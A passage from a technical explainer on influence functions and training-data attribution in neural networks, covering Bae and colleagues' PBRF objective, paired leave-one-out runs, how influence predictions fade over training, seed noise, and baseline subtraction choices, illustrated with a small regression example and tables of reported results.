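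| Solver error | A cheap estimate replaces the exact solution of the simplified problem |

They call the last two parts errors because these come from inexact calculation. Each of the other three is a gap between two well-defined quantities, so neither quantity is wrong.

The warm-start gap arises because a network can fit its data in many ways. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0. Training on one example moves the first parameter to 1, and training on another moves the second parameter to 1. If the investigator deletes the second example and retrains from scratch, the second parameter stays at 0, but if they continue training the finished model, it stays at 1 because nothing in the remaining data changes it.

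The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^f\rVert^2$ to the objective. The penalty reduces the drift, the movement that further training causes by itself, but does not eliminate it. In the four-number regression, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ makes the full-dataset run end at 2.8 instead of 3.

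The non-convergence gap contains the drift. A leave-one-out run with a proximity penalty still minimises the training loss on the remaining examples, so it trains the model for longer. The next run in the chain uses the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) objective, for which the finished parameters are already optimal.

The linearisation step treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters, and the loss as a quadratic function of the outputs. The exact solution to the resulting problem is the damped influence formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix as its curvature matrix. Unlike the Hessian, this matrix never has downward curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs. Inverting it takes too much computation for a large network, so Bae and colleagues used an iterative method called LiSSA. The solver error is the inaccuracy this method introduces.

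### The size of the five parts

For each model, Bae and colleagues picked 20 training examples at random and ran the chain of experiments for each one. The runs that continued from the finished model lasted half as many epochs as the original training. Retraining from scratch lasted one and a half times as many epochs as the original training, to match the combined length of the original training and the continued run. It followed the original batch order until it reached the length of the original training.

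They measured each part as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The table gives the results for some of their models.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
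| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Small Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, every part is zero to three decimal places because the model has a single optimum and had converged. The Transformer is a two-layer language model that Bae and colleagues stopped training after 10 epochs because it began to overfit. Its largest part was the non-convergence gap, at about 62. This is only 3.7 more than the warm-start gap, which has a reported spread of 5.1, so it is uncertain which of the two is larger.

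Sizes are comparable only within a row. The Transformer has an output for every word in its vocabulary and the Concrete network has only one, so the Transformer's distances would be larger even if each output changed by the same amount. The parts also don't add up to the total mismatch, because each is a distance between successive networks and a later step can undo some of an earlier one. Their sum is only an upper limit on the total.

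A large non-convergence gap also does not necessarily mean a poor correlation for a single test output, because the shift may be the same in every run. The shift may be nearly the same across runs for the Transformer. Its non-convergence gap had a reported spread of only 1.0, presumably over the 20 removed examples, so the size of the gap hardly depended on which example was removed.

Bae and colleagues varied the original training of a small MNIST network from 100 to 9,000 epochs and found that, as expected, the non-convergence gap shrank with longer training. They found no strong relationship between network depth and any of the parts, whereas Basu and colleagues had linked depth to fragile estimates.

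### An objective that starts at its minimum

Write $f_j(\theta)$ for the network's output on training example $j$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss on that example as a function of the output. After removing example $i$, the PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f_j(\theta),f_j(\theta^f)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^f\rVert^2 .$$

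The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at a new output exceeds a straight-line forecast from the old output:

$$D_j(u,v)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(v)-\nabla\ell_j(v)^\top(u-v).$$

In the four-number regression, the model predicts 2 for the example $y=6$, where the loss is 8 and its slope is −4. If the prediction rises to 3, the straight line gives a loss of 4. The actual loss is 4.5, so the divergence is 0.5. For this squared-error loss, the divergence is always $\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, which doesn't depend on the label. The first term is therefore the training loss on a dataset whose labels are the model's own predictions. The same is true, up to a constant, of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

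The second term removes the example by subtracting its loss. The first term still includes the example's divergence, and subtracting the loss from that divergence leaves only a constant and a term that is linear in the example's prediction. The objective therefore holds the predictions on the other examples in place while pushing the prediction on the removed example in the direction that raises its loss. The third term is the proximity penalty.

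Before any example is removed, the objective contains only the divergences and the proximity penalty. The divergences cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy even when the loss is not convex in the parameters. The penalty cannot be negative either. Both are zero at the finished parameters, so these parameters are optimal. Barez and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not training has converged. Training further on this objective with nothing removed would therefore leave the parameters unchanged.

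A derivation in *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) implies that the objective also reduces run noise. The gradient of each example's divergence is zero at the finished parameters, so batches move the parameters only after removing the example has started to move them. In ordinary training, individual batches move the parameters even at convergence.

For the four numbers without damping, multiplying the objective by 4 and setting its derivative to zero gives

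$$4(\theta-2)-(\theta-y)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta-2=\frac{2-y}{3}.$$

The table compares this result with full-dataset subtraction when the runs continue until they converge. The test output is $\theta$.

| Example left out | Unadjusted score | Full-dataset subtraction | PBRF | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| $y=2$ | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| $y=3$ | 1.00 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
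| $y=6$ | 0 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −1.00 |

The PBRF score is the new test output minus the original model's output. Using the original output as the baseline fails for ordinary further training, but it works here because the objective produces no drift. The influence scores are three quarters of the PBRF scores because the influence formula divides by the curvature of all four examples, while the PBRF uses the curvature of only the remaining three. This difference is the linearisation error.

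Full-dataset subtraction and the PBRF disagree about $y=2$ and $y=3$. The full-dataset run takes the model to 3, where $y=2$ pulls the prediction down and $y=3$ has no pull. The PBRF keeps the model near 2, where $y=2$ has no pull and $y=3$ pulls the prediction up. The subtraction therefore describes how a further-trained model depends on each example, while the PBRF describes the current model. The two scores were proportional after a single short step, when full-dataset subtraction gave $0.1(2-y)$. They would both be $(3-y)/3$ if the developer had trained to convergence at $\theta=3$.

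*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* removes the drift in another way, by finding parameters where the gradient of the changed training loss equals the gradient left over when the original training stopped. In the four-number regression, the leftover gradient is −4. Without example $y$, the gradient of the remaining loss is −4 at $\theta=(8-y)/3$, which is again $(2-y)/3$ above 2.

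The same paper criticises earlier analyses, including that of Bae and colleagues, for relying on strict convexity. Bae and colleagues do assume that the PBRF objective is strongly convex when they derive the influence formula from it. Choi and colleagues use weaker assumptions, namely that the loss is convex in the outputs and that there is some damping. Under these assumptions, the finished parameters are the only minimum before the removal, and a small reduction in an example's weight moves that minimum smoothly. The assumptions do not guarantee a single minimum once the example is removed completely.

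### Subtracting parameters instead of outputs

In an appendix, Bae and colleagues describe a method that keeps the ordinary training loss. Two-stage retraining continues training from the finished model twice, once on the full dataset and once without the example. It subtracts one set of final parameters from the other and adds the difference back to the original parameters:

$$\theta^{\text{two-stage}}_i=\theta^f+(\theta_{-i}-\theta_{\text{full}}).$$

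The score is the test output at these parameters minus the original model's test output. All the removed examples can share one full-dataset run, so 20 examples need 21 runs instead of 40, although Bae and colleagues say that the method requires training twice.

They tested the method on networks with two hidden layers, trained for 1,000 epochs and then for another 500. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss that each method produced.

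| Dataset | Plain further training | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The Spearman correlations also rose on all four datasets. On MNIST, they were −0.14 for plain further training, 0.53 for two-stage retraining and 0.81 for the PBRF.

The individual figures are imprecise. If each comes from 20 removed examples, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.10 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.52 on Concrete and −0.23 to 0.62 for the correlation of 0.24. The figures also depend on how influence is computed. With the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian, the correlation for plain further training on Energy was 0.09 instead of 0.44. But two-stage retraining did better than plain further training on every dataset and by both measures,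 which is fairly good evidence that it is an improvement.

This improvement may look puzzling, since subtracting the full-dataset run's output from every score cannot change a correlation for a single test output. Subtracting parameters can change it, because it changes where the investigator measures the test output. Let $d_i=\theta_{-i}-\theta_{\text{full}}$ be the parameter shift due to the missing example. For small shifts, the two subtractions give approximately

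$$\text{outputs: } \nabla g(\theta_{\text{full}})^\top d_i,\qquad \text{parameters: } \nabla g(\theta^f)^\top d_i .$$

Output subtraction uses the test output's gradient after further training, while parameter subtraction, like the influence formula, uses its gradient at the finished model. The two gradients may differ a lot after 500 more epochs.

They can even have opposite signs. Suppose the test output in the four-number regression is the squared-error loss on a test example at 2.5. Raising the prediction lowers the loss at $\theta=2$, where the prediction is too low, but increases the loss at $\theta=3$, where it is too high. The table shows the scores when all the runs converge.

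| Example left out | $d_i$ | Output subtraction | Parameter subtraction | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 0.67 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.125 |
| $y=2$ | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0 |
| $y=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| $y=6$ | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The correlation with the influence formula is −0.78 for output subtraction and 0.95 for parameter subtraction. The loss on this test example is 0.125 at both parameter values, 2 and 3, so further training on the full dataset does not change it. Output subtraction therefore leaves the scores unchanged, even though the drift has reversed the relationship between the examples and the test loss.

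Pooling scores across test examples could also explain the improvement. Bae and colleagues measured the loss on several randomly selected test examples but did not explain how they combined the results. If they pooled the scores, plain further training would have added a different shift for each test example, and output subtraction would also have removed those shifts. They did not test output subtraction, so their results cannot show whether subtracting parameters works better.

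Parameter subtraction also has the weakness that it produces parameters no training run reached. It assumes that a shift measured near the end of the full-dataset run would have a similar effect at the original parameters, which is reasonable after a short drift but may fail in a deep network after a long one. Wei and colleagues instead subtract outputs and average over seeds, so they compare only networks that training produced.

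Several differences could explain why the PBRF matched the influence estimates more closely than two-stage retraining did. In two-stage retraining, the model drifts while the missing example affects it, so $d_i$ depends on gradients that the influence formula does not use. In the four-number case, $d_i$ is $(3-y)/3$ and the PBRF shift is $(2-y)/3$. The PBRF objective also includes the same damping as the influence formula and produces less run noise. Bae and colleagues used a tenth of the original learning rate for the PBRF, which would reduce noise further. They do not report lowering the rate for ordinary further training, so part of the PBRF's advantage may come from the smaller steps.

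### A target built to match the formula

For five networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates had Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.28 to 0.51 with plain further training. They conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, because these estimates accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. The 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes the PBRF as a "prediction-constrained" form of leave-one-out influence and accepts that influence functions approximate it accurately.

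The obvious objection is that Bae and colleagues built the PBRF to match the formula. Their objective includes the formula's damping and removes the drift that the formula leaves out, and the PBRF and the formula agree exactly for a small enough change in an example's weight. A high correlation therefore shows that linearisation and the solver introduce little error, but not that the PBRF measures what an investigator wants to know.

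The agreement is still informative because it could have failed. Removing an example completely is a finite change, and the PBRF keeps the full nonlinear network. The linearisation error did rise sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data. The PBRF also gives researchers a fixed target for comparing estimation methods. Grosse and colleagues used it to check that a much faster way of estimating influence was about as accurate as LiSSA. They say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena that interest them, and they expect it to miss large changes such as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations.

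Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not need an exact match with retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the examples by the PBRF's estimate of how removing each one would affect its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. Influence functions performed similarly to the PBRF.

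This is good evidence that the PBRF is useful, but not that it is better than other measures of sensitivity. A mislabelled example often has a large loss gradient, so it would score highly on many measures. Wei and colleagues report that their adjusted further-training scores also detect mislabelled examples. Like further training, the PBRF cannot show what a model would have learned without an example.

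### The PBRF in recent work

The PBRF is now a standard justification for influence scores on networks that have not converged. Barez and colleagues use it in their 2026 survey to derive the damped Gauss–Newton formula. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers extended it in 2025 to the effect of editing connections in a graph that a neural network analyses.

Choi and colleagues use the PBRF in place of retraining to test estimates for groups of examples. They found that multiplying the standard estimate, the sum of the group members' influence scores, by a single fitted factor made it more accurate. Splitting each group into two clusters, each with its own factor, improved it further. For a logistic regression model with 30% of its training data removed, the median $R^2$, which penalises errors in size as well as order, was 0.891 with one factor and 0.945 with two. For an image network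 with 1% removed, it was 0.965 and 0.975. These figures measure how well the estimates predict the PBRF, so they would apply to actual retraining only where the PBRF and retraining agree.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use the PBRF to interpret scores without running leave-one-out experiments. Their method steers a language model by shifting its internal activations towards those produced by examples of a concept. Existing methods weight all the examples equally, but theirs gives more weight to examples with high influence on the concept. They cite the PBRF to argue that such an example strengthens the concept while changing the model's other predictions relatively little. The method outperformed comparable steering methods at suppressing toxic text and encouraging truthful answers, which supports the weighting as a practical tool but does not show whether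 the scores match the effect of removing an example.

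## Paired runs with the same batches, and how the example's effect becomes unpredictable

A control run that makes the same random choices as the leave-one-out run can remove much of the run noise as well as the drift, while keeping the ordinary training loss. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues used such pairs of runs in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. Both runs in a pair started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of parameters), trained on the same batches in the same order, and shared the random choices of dropout, which switches off different parts of a network at each step. They differed only in the weight of one training example.

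At step $t$, the control run used the loss on that step's batch, $L_{B_t}(\theta)$. The other run used

$$L_{B_t}(\theta)-\tfrac{1}{100}L(z_i,\theta).$$

It therefore subtracted the example's loss at every step, whether or not the example was in the batch. The score was the test loss in this run minus the test loss in the control run at the same step. This method is full-dataset subtraction with shared randomness.

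### Why shared batches reduce the noise

Let $X$ be the test output after the leave-one-out run and $Y$ the test output after the full-dataset run. If their standard deviations over seeds are $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y.$$

With independent seeds, $\rho$ is zero and the two variances add. With the same seed, a batch order that raises one output usually raises the other, so $\rho$ is positive and the last term cancels the noise the runs share.

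Suppose each run's output has a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing the example changes the output by 0.01 on average. With independent seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.14, and reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 800 pairs. If the outputs in each pair have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.014 and 8 pairs are enough.

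The four-number regression shows the same thing on a small scale. The table gives the effect of leaving out $y=1$ when the investigator again updates $\theta$ on one number at a time.

| Leave-one-out run | Full-dataset run | Same order? | Difference in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | Yes | 0.14 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | No | 0.22 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | No | −0.003 |

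The paired and unpaired differences have the same average, 0.107, but the unpaired ones are three times as spread out and one has the wrong sign. Some noise remains even with pairing. The example has a smaller effect when it comes first, because the later updates partly undo it.

Pairing also makes the ranking of the examples more reliable, because the leave-one-out runs for one seed share their batches with each other as well as with the control.

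Researchers who compare training algorithms pair their runs for the same reason, a practice that *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy, points out that pairing has no advantage if outcomes under the same seed are uncorrelated.

Deleting an example, instead of subtracting its loss, changes every later batch if the next example moves up to fill the gap. *LoRIF* avoided this by leaving the gap open, so one batch had seven sequences instead of eight. Another experiment in the paper deleted up to 25% of the training text and kept the number of epochs fixed. Those runs took fewer steps than the control, so subtracting the control did not fully remove the effect of the amount of training. *LoRIF* therefore relied mainly on comparisons between deletions of the same size.

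### How strong the subtraction is

Subtracting a hundredth of an example's loss at every step is a much stronger change than removing the example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Schioppa and colleagues used batches of 128, so each image appears about once every 391 steps. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, an image has a weight of 1/128 when it appears, or 1/50,000 per step on average. The subtracted weight of 1/100 per step is 500 times as large, so the run trains the model to do worse on the image instead of just leaving it out. The PBRF objective also subtracts the example's loss, but only with the weight that the example had in training.

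The effect then starts at the first step and is large enough to measure, whereas after an ordinary deletion the two runs would stay identical until the batch that should have contained the image. But dividing the measured effect by 500 gives the effect of a deletion only if the model's response is proportional to the weight, which is less likely with a stronger change.

### The predictions fade

Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence scores could predict the difference between paired runs. They used BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each model, they computed influence scores once, at the starting checkpoint. After each step of further training, they correlated the scores for all 512 pairs of training and test examples with the measured differences in test loss. They repeated the experiment nine times with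 different examples.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high. With TracIn, a gradient product method, it peaked at about 0.3 and took more steps to reach zero. Starting BERT from a later checkpoint produced the same pattern. The correlation fell more slowly when the researchers fine-tuned BERT with plain gradient steps instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

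A correlation near zero can also come from a poor calculation. When Schioppa and colleagues inverted the curvature matrix with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the influence scores never predicted anything. The researchers had to switch to a related method without that assumption.

In this result, which they call the "fading" of influence, predictions of the example's effect become less accurate. The effect itself doesn't disappear, and the parameters of runs with different losses move further apart.

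The fading is partly due to drift, which makes the gradients from the starting checkpoint out of date. For the test example at 2.5 in the four-number regression, the influence formula's correlation with the adjusted scores falls from 0.97 after one step to −0.78 once the runs converge. Even a perfect control cannot prevent this, because each example's effect on the test loss has really changed.

### How a small difference grows

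Schioppa and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which is that the two runs in a pair move apart. Let $u_t$ be the distance between their parameters after $t$ steps. The changed loss pushes them apart by at most $\eta_t C\varepsilon$ at each step, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the example's weight and $C$ limits the size of the resulting change in the gradient. Once the parameters differ, the two runs also compute their gradients at different places. If the gradient changes by at most $A$ per unit of distance, this adds at most $\eta_t A u_t$, so

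$$u_{t+1}\le(1+\eta_t A)\,u_t+\eta_t C\varepsilon.$$

The distance can therefore grow like a debt with compound interest. The researchers' theorem gives a limit on the distance after $T$ steps in terms of the summed learning rate $S$:

$$u_T\le C\varepsilon S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

When $AS$ rises from 1 to 3, the exponential rises from about 7 to about 400. Influence formulas assume that the parameter change is proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a factor that stays moderate. If the factor grows exponentially, even a small change in weight eventually moves the runs too far apart for a linear approximation.

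The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance between the runs, and the actual distance depends on the shape of the loss. In the four-number regression, the loss curves upwards, so the full-dataset run and the run without $y=6$ never end up more than 1 apart. Where the loss curves downwards, a step can increase the distance. If each step multiplied it by 1.1, a distance of 0.001 would grow to about 0.12 in 50 steps.

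Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance by giving 16 training examples extra weight. For both BERT and the ResNet, the distance grew quickly at first, then more slowly but still exponentially in the summed learning rate. The fitted growth rates in the slower phase were between 30 and 130. At the learning rate of 0.00001 that they used to fine-tune BERT, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

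A paired control still isolates the example's effect after the two runs diverge, because the example was the only difference in their training. But the size and even the sign of that effect may depend on which batches came later. The runs' outputs also become less correlated, so pairing removes less noise.

The distance between paired runs may not always grow exponentially. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with identical random choices after slightly changing the parameters of one network in each pair. The distance between ResNets on CIFAR-10 did not grow exponentially over training. This result may be compatible with that of Schioppa and colleagues, because Kwok and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, which would slow growth that is exponential in the summed learning rate. Kwok and colleagues also changed the parameters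 once, whereas Schioppa and colleagues changed the loss at every step.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to make two networks reach different solutions, but halfway through training only very large changes had this effect. This gives some reason to expect further training to be more stable, since it starts from a finished model. However, longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, so an investigator cannot assume that a finished model is stable.

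### Predicting the effect over a whole run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) showed that the effect of removing data can remain predictable for much longer. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, as in a paired experiment. They then differentiated through every step of training, instead of using gradients from one checkpoint, to calculate how the test loss depends on each example's weight. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured losses for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97.

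These results contradict Schioppa and colleagues' conclusion that influence methods can predict only a limited number of steps. But accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. For each test output, their method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but researchers can often modify them so that they are.

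*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to measure smoothness with three training runs. The first uses the original training set-up, the second makes a small change to it, and the third adds the same change again. If training is smooth, most parameters move in the same direction both times. An investigator could first use this test on further training to find out how long the leave-one-out runs can be before their results become unpredictable.

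### Differences between seeds

A paired score describes one batch order and may not hold for another. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, 2024) accounts for order by defining an example's influence as what would change if it were missing from one particular training step. In that paper, examples used near the beginning and end of training had the most influence on the final model.

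In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated an example's score as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. They trained small image classifiers from scratch, with and without each training example, and tested whether each score differed from zero by more than the noise. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect is zero, so a high value means noise could explain the score. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test examples.

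| Training set | Starting parameters vary | Only the batches vary |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Varying the starting parameters caused more noise than varying the batches, which favours further training over retraining from scratch. Larger models were noisier. When only the batches varied, the average p-value on MNIST rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting scores only for the few pairs of training and test examples where the training example's effect on the test example is consistent across runs.

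Their test may exaggerate the noise because it compares every run without the example to every full run, instead of pairing runs that shared a seed. If the examples had no effect and the runs were independent, the p-values would average about 0.5. The actual average was 0.692, which suggests that the runs were positively correlated. If so, a paired test would have found less noise.

One response is to average the noise away. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, and *LoRIF* averaged its paired differences over 50. Even then, the two attribution methods that *LoRIF* tested had mean Spearman correlations of only 0.40 and 0.36 with the measured effects.

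Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much noise lowers such correlations when researchers retrain on many different subsets of the data. If $r$ is the correlation without noise, the expected correlation with $R$ seeds per subset is

$$r_R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true effects. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Perfect predictions would therefore have a correlation of only 0.47 with one seed and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it. This gives a better estimate of a method's accuracy, but it does not make the measured effect of any particular subset more precise.

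Removing one example has a smaller effect than changing a whole subset, so $\lambda$ should be larger in leave-one-out experiments. If noise alone explains Basu and colleagues' low ImageNet correlations, $\lambda$ is about 43, and perfect predictions would need about 185 seeds to reach a correlation of 0.9.

### Randomness as part of the answer

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats randomness between training runs as part of what attribution should measure. It defines an example's influence as the change in the whole distribution of outputs when the example is missing. This includes the change in the variance as well as the change in the mean, which averaging over seeds estimates. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different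 example had the largest effect on the mean.

A milder case occurs in the four-number regression. Over all possible orders, one pass through the data ends at 2.344 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Without $y=2$, the average is 2.361 and the standard deviation is 0.034. Removing the example hardly changes the mean but reduces the spread, partly because the pass is one step shorter. An investigator who keeps only the average of the paired differences would miss the change in spread.

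*f-INE* (2025) also compares distributions. It measures an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish the results with the example from the results without it. By this measure, an effect counts for less if the outputs vary a lot between runs.

Removing the example sometimes changes the data the model sees later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies systems whose behaviour influences their future training data. In such systems, forcing both runs to use the same batches would remove part of the example's effect along with the noise.

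Which view is more useful depends on what the investigator wants to know. A developer who plans to retrain a model will get one outcome from the distribution, so it matters whether an example makes that outcome less predictable. Someone studying a finished model already has the outcome, and the only randomness comes from the further training used to test it. Averaging over seeds makes sense in that case because the batch order is part of the test, not the model.

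## Subtracting the full-dataset run or subtracting the mean

Wei and colleagues combine a control run with averaging over seeds. Their gold-standard score for training example $i$ is

$$a_i^*=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(\theta_{-i}^{\xi})-g(\theta_{\text{full}}^{\xi})\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices of a run and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ for the average over them.

For retraining from scratch, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the corresponding score as an average treatment effect, a term used in experiments such as drug trials for the average difference a treatment makes compared with no treatment. Here the treatment is removing the example, and the full-dataset run is the control.

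Nobody can average over every possible seed, so Wei and colleagues estimated the score from 100 of them. They tried two baselines. With $r$ seeds, full-dataset subtraction gives

$$v_i=\frac1r\sum_{s=1}^{r}\Big[g(\theta_{-i}^{(s)})-g(\theta_{\text{full}}^{(s)})\Big].$$

Mean subtraction replaces the full-dataset run with the average over the $l$ leave-one-out runs that used the same seed:

$$a_i=\frac1r\sum_{s=1}^{r}\Big[g(\theta_{-i}^{(s)})-\frac1l\sum_{k=1}^{l}g(\theta_{-k}^{(s)})\Big].$$

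These formulas are closely related. Every $v_i$ contains the same full-dataset output, which cancels when we subtract the average of the $v_i$, written $\bar v$, from each of them. The result is

$$a_i=v_i-\bar v.$$

For a given test output, the two sets of scores therefore differ by the same constant, $\bar v$, for every example. They rank the examples identically and have the same Pearson and Spearman correlations with any set of predictions. The choice between them depends on whether $\bar v$ is a real effect or an error.

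The definition of the gold standard uses the full-dataset run as its baseline, and the conference slides by Wei and colleagues include no other. The main results in the paper, however, use mean subtraction.

### Six datasets and 100 seeds

The experiments covered tables of numbers, images and text. The networks for the four tabular datasets had two hidden layers of 128 units each.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Network | Examples left out | Original training | Further training |
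|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength of concrete | Small network | 100 | 1,000 epochs, rate 0.3 | 500 epochs, rate 0.03 |
| Energy | Energy efficiency of buildings | Small network | 100 | 1,000 epochs, rate 0.3 | 500 epochs, rate 0.03 |
| FICO | Credit risk | Small network | 100 | 1,000 epochs, rate 0.001 | 200 epochs, rate 0.0001 |
| Folktables | Income above 50,000 dollars | Small network | 100 | 100 epochs, rate 0.01 | 25 epochs, rate 0.0001 |
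| CIFAR-10 | Object in an image | ResNet-9 | 50 | 50 epochs, rate 0.4 | 10 epochs, rate 0.04 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film review | BERT | 50 | 19 epochs, rate 0.00001 | 1 epoch, rate 0.000001 |

Wei and colleagues say they cut the learning rate to a tenth because a finished model is closer to convergence than an untrained one, but the rates they list for Folktables imply a cut to a hundredth.

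They chose the left-out examples at random. The test outputs were the losses on 100 random test examples, or on all test examples for Concrete and Energy. To remove an example, they subtracted $1/n$ of its loss at every step, which approximately cancels its normal weight in training. The seed fixed the order of the examples, and each leave-one-out run had a matching full-dataset run with the same seed.

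One further-training run of BERT took about 12 minutes. Leaving out each of 50 examples in turn, with 100 seeds per example, requires 5,000 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. Adding a full-dataset run for every seed requires only 100 more runs, or 2%, so saving compute is a weak reason to prefer mean subtraction.

### Folktables and SST-2

At regular points during further training, Wei and colleagues compared the measured scores with scores calculated from the finished model's gradients. They plotted the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over the test examples. On Concrete, Energy, FICO and CIFAR-10, the plots looked similar whichever baseline they subtracted.

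On Folktables and SST-2, subtracting the full-dataset run produced very noisy curves. Wei and colleagues attribute the noise to a "non-negligible constant bias" in the scores. At any one epoch, all the scores for a test output were too high or too low by the same amount, and this amount varied from epoch to epoch. Subtracting the mean removes this bias, so they used that method for their main results.

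Even a small shift can matter if most scores are close to zero, as they were on SST-2. Only one or two of the 50 training examples stood out at either end of the range. The negative phrase "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive phrase "a fresh infusion" were the most influential for almost every test review. Suppose these two have true scores of −1 and 1, the other 48 have scores of 0, and a formula predicts all 50 perfectly. Adding 0.2 to every measured score lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.71, because the squares of the 50 small errors add up to as much as the squares of the two real effects.

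Wei and colleagues repeated their main comparison with Spearman correlation, which such a shift cannot change, and found broadly the same pattern.

They also tested whether further-training scores can detect mislabelled examples. They flipped the labels of 20% of the tested training examples, then scored all the tested examples after one epoch of further training. The scores correctly ranked a random mislabelled example against a random correctly labelled one 99.5% of the time on SST-2, 75.8% on FICO and 62.7% on Folktables, where guessing would give 50%. If every example's score came from the same test outputs, a shift shared by all the scores could not have changed these figures. The SST-2 result therefore suggests that the scores contained clear information about the examples even though their zero point was unreliable.

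### What mean subtraction estimates

Let $e_i$ be the true effect of removing example $i$ on the test output, and $\bar e$ the average effect across the tested examples. With enough seeds, full-dataset subtraction approaches $e_i$, provided the full-dataset run differs from the others only by including the removed example. Mean subtraction approaches $e_i-\bar e$, which is how much more removing example $i$ raises the test output than removing a tested example does on average.

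In the four-number regression, the leave-one-out runs end at 2.3 on average after one step, and the full-dataset run ends at 2.4.

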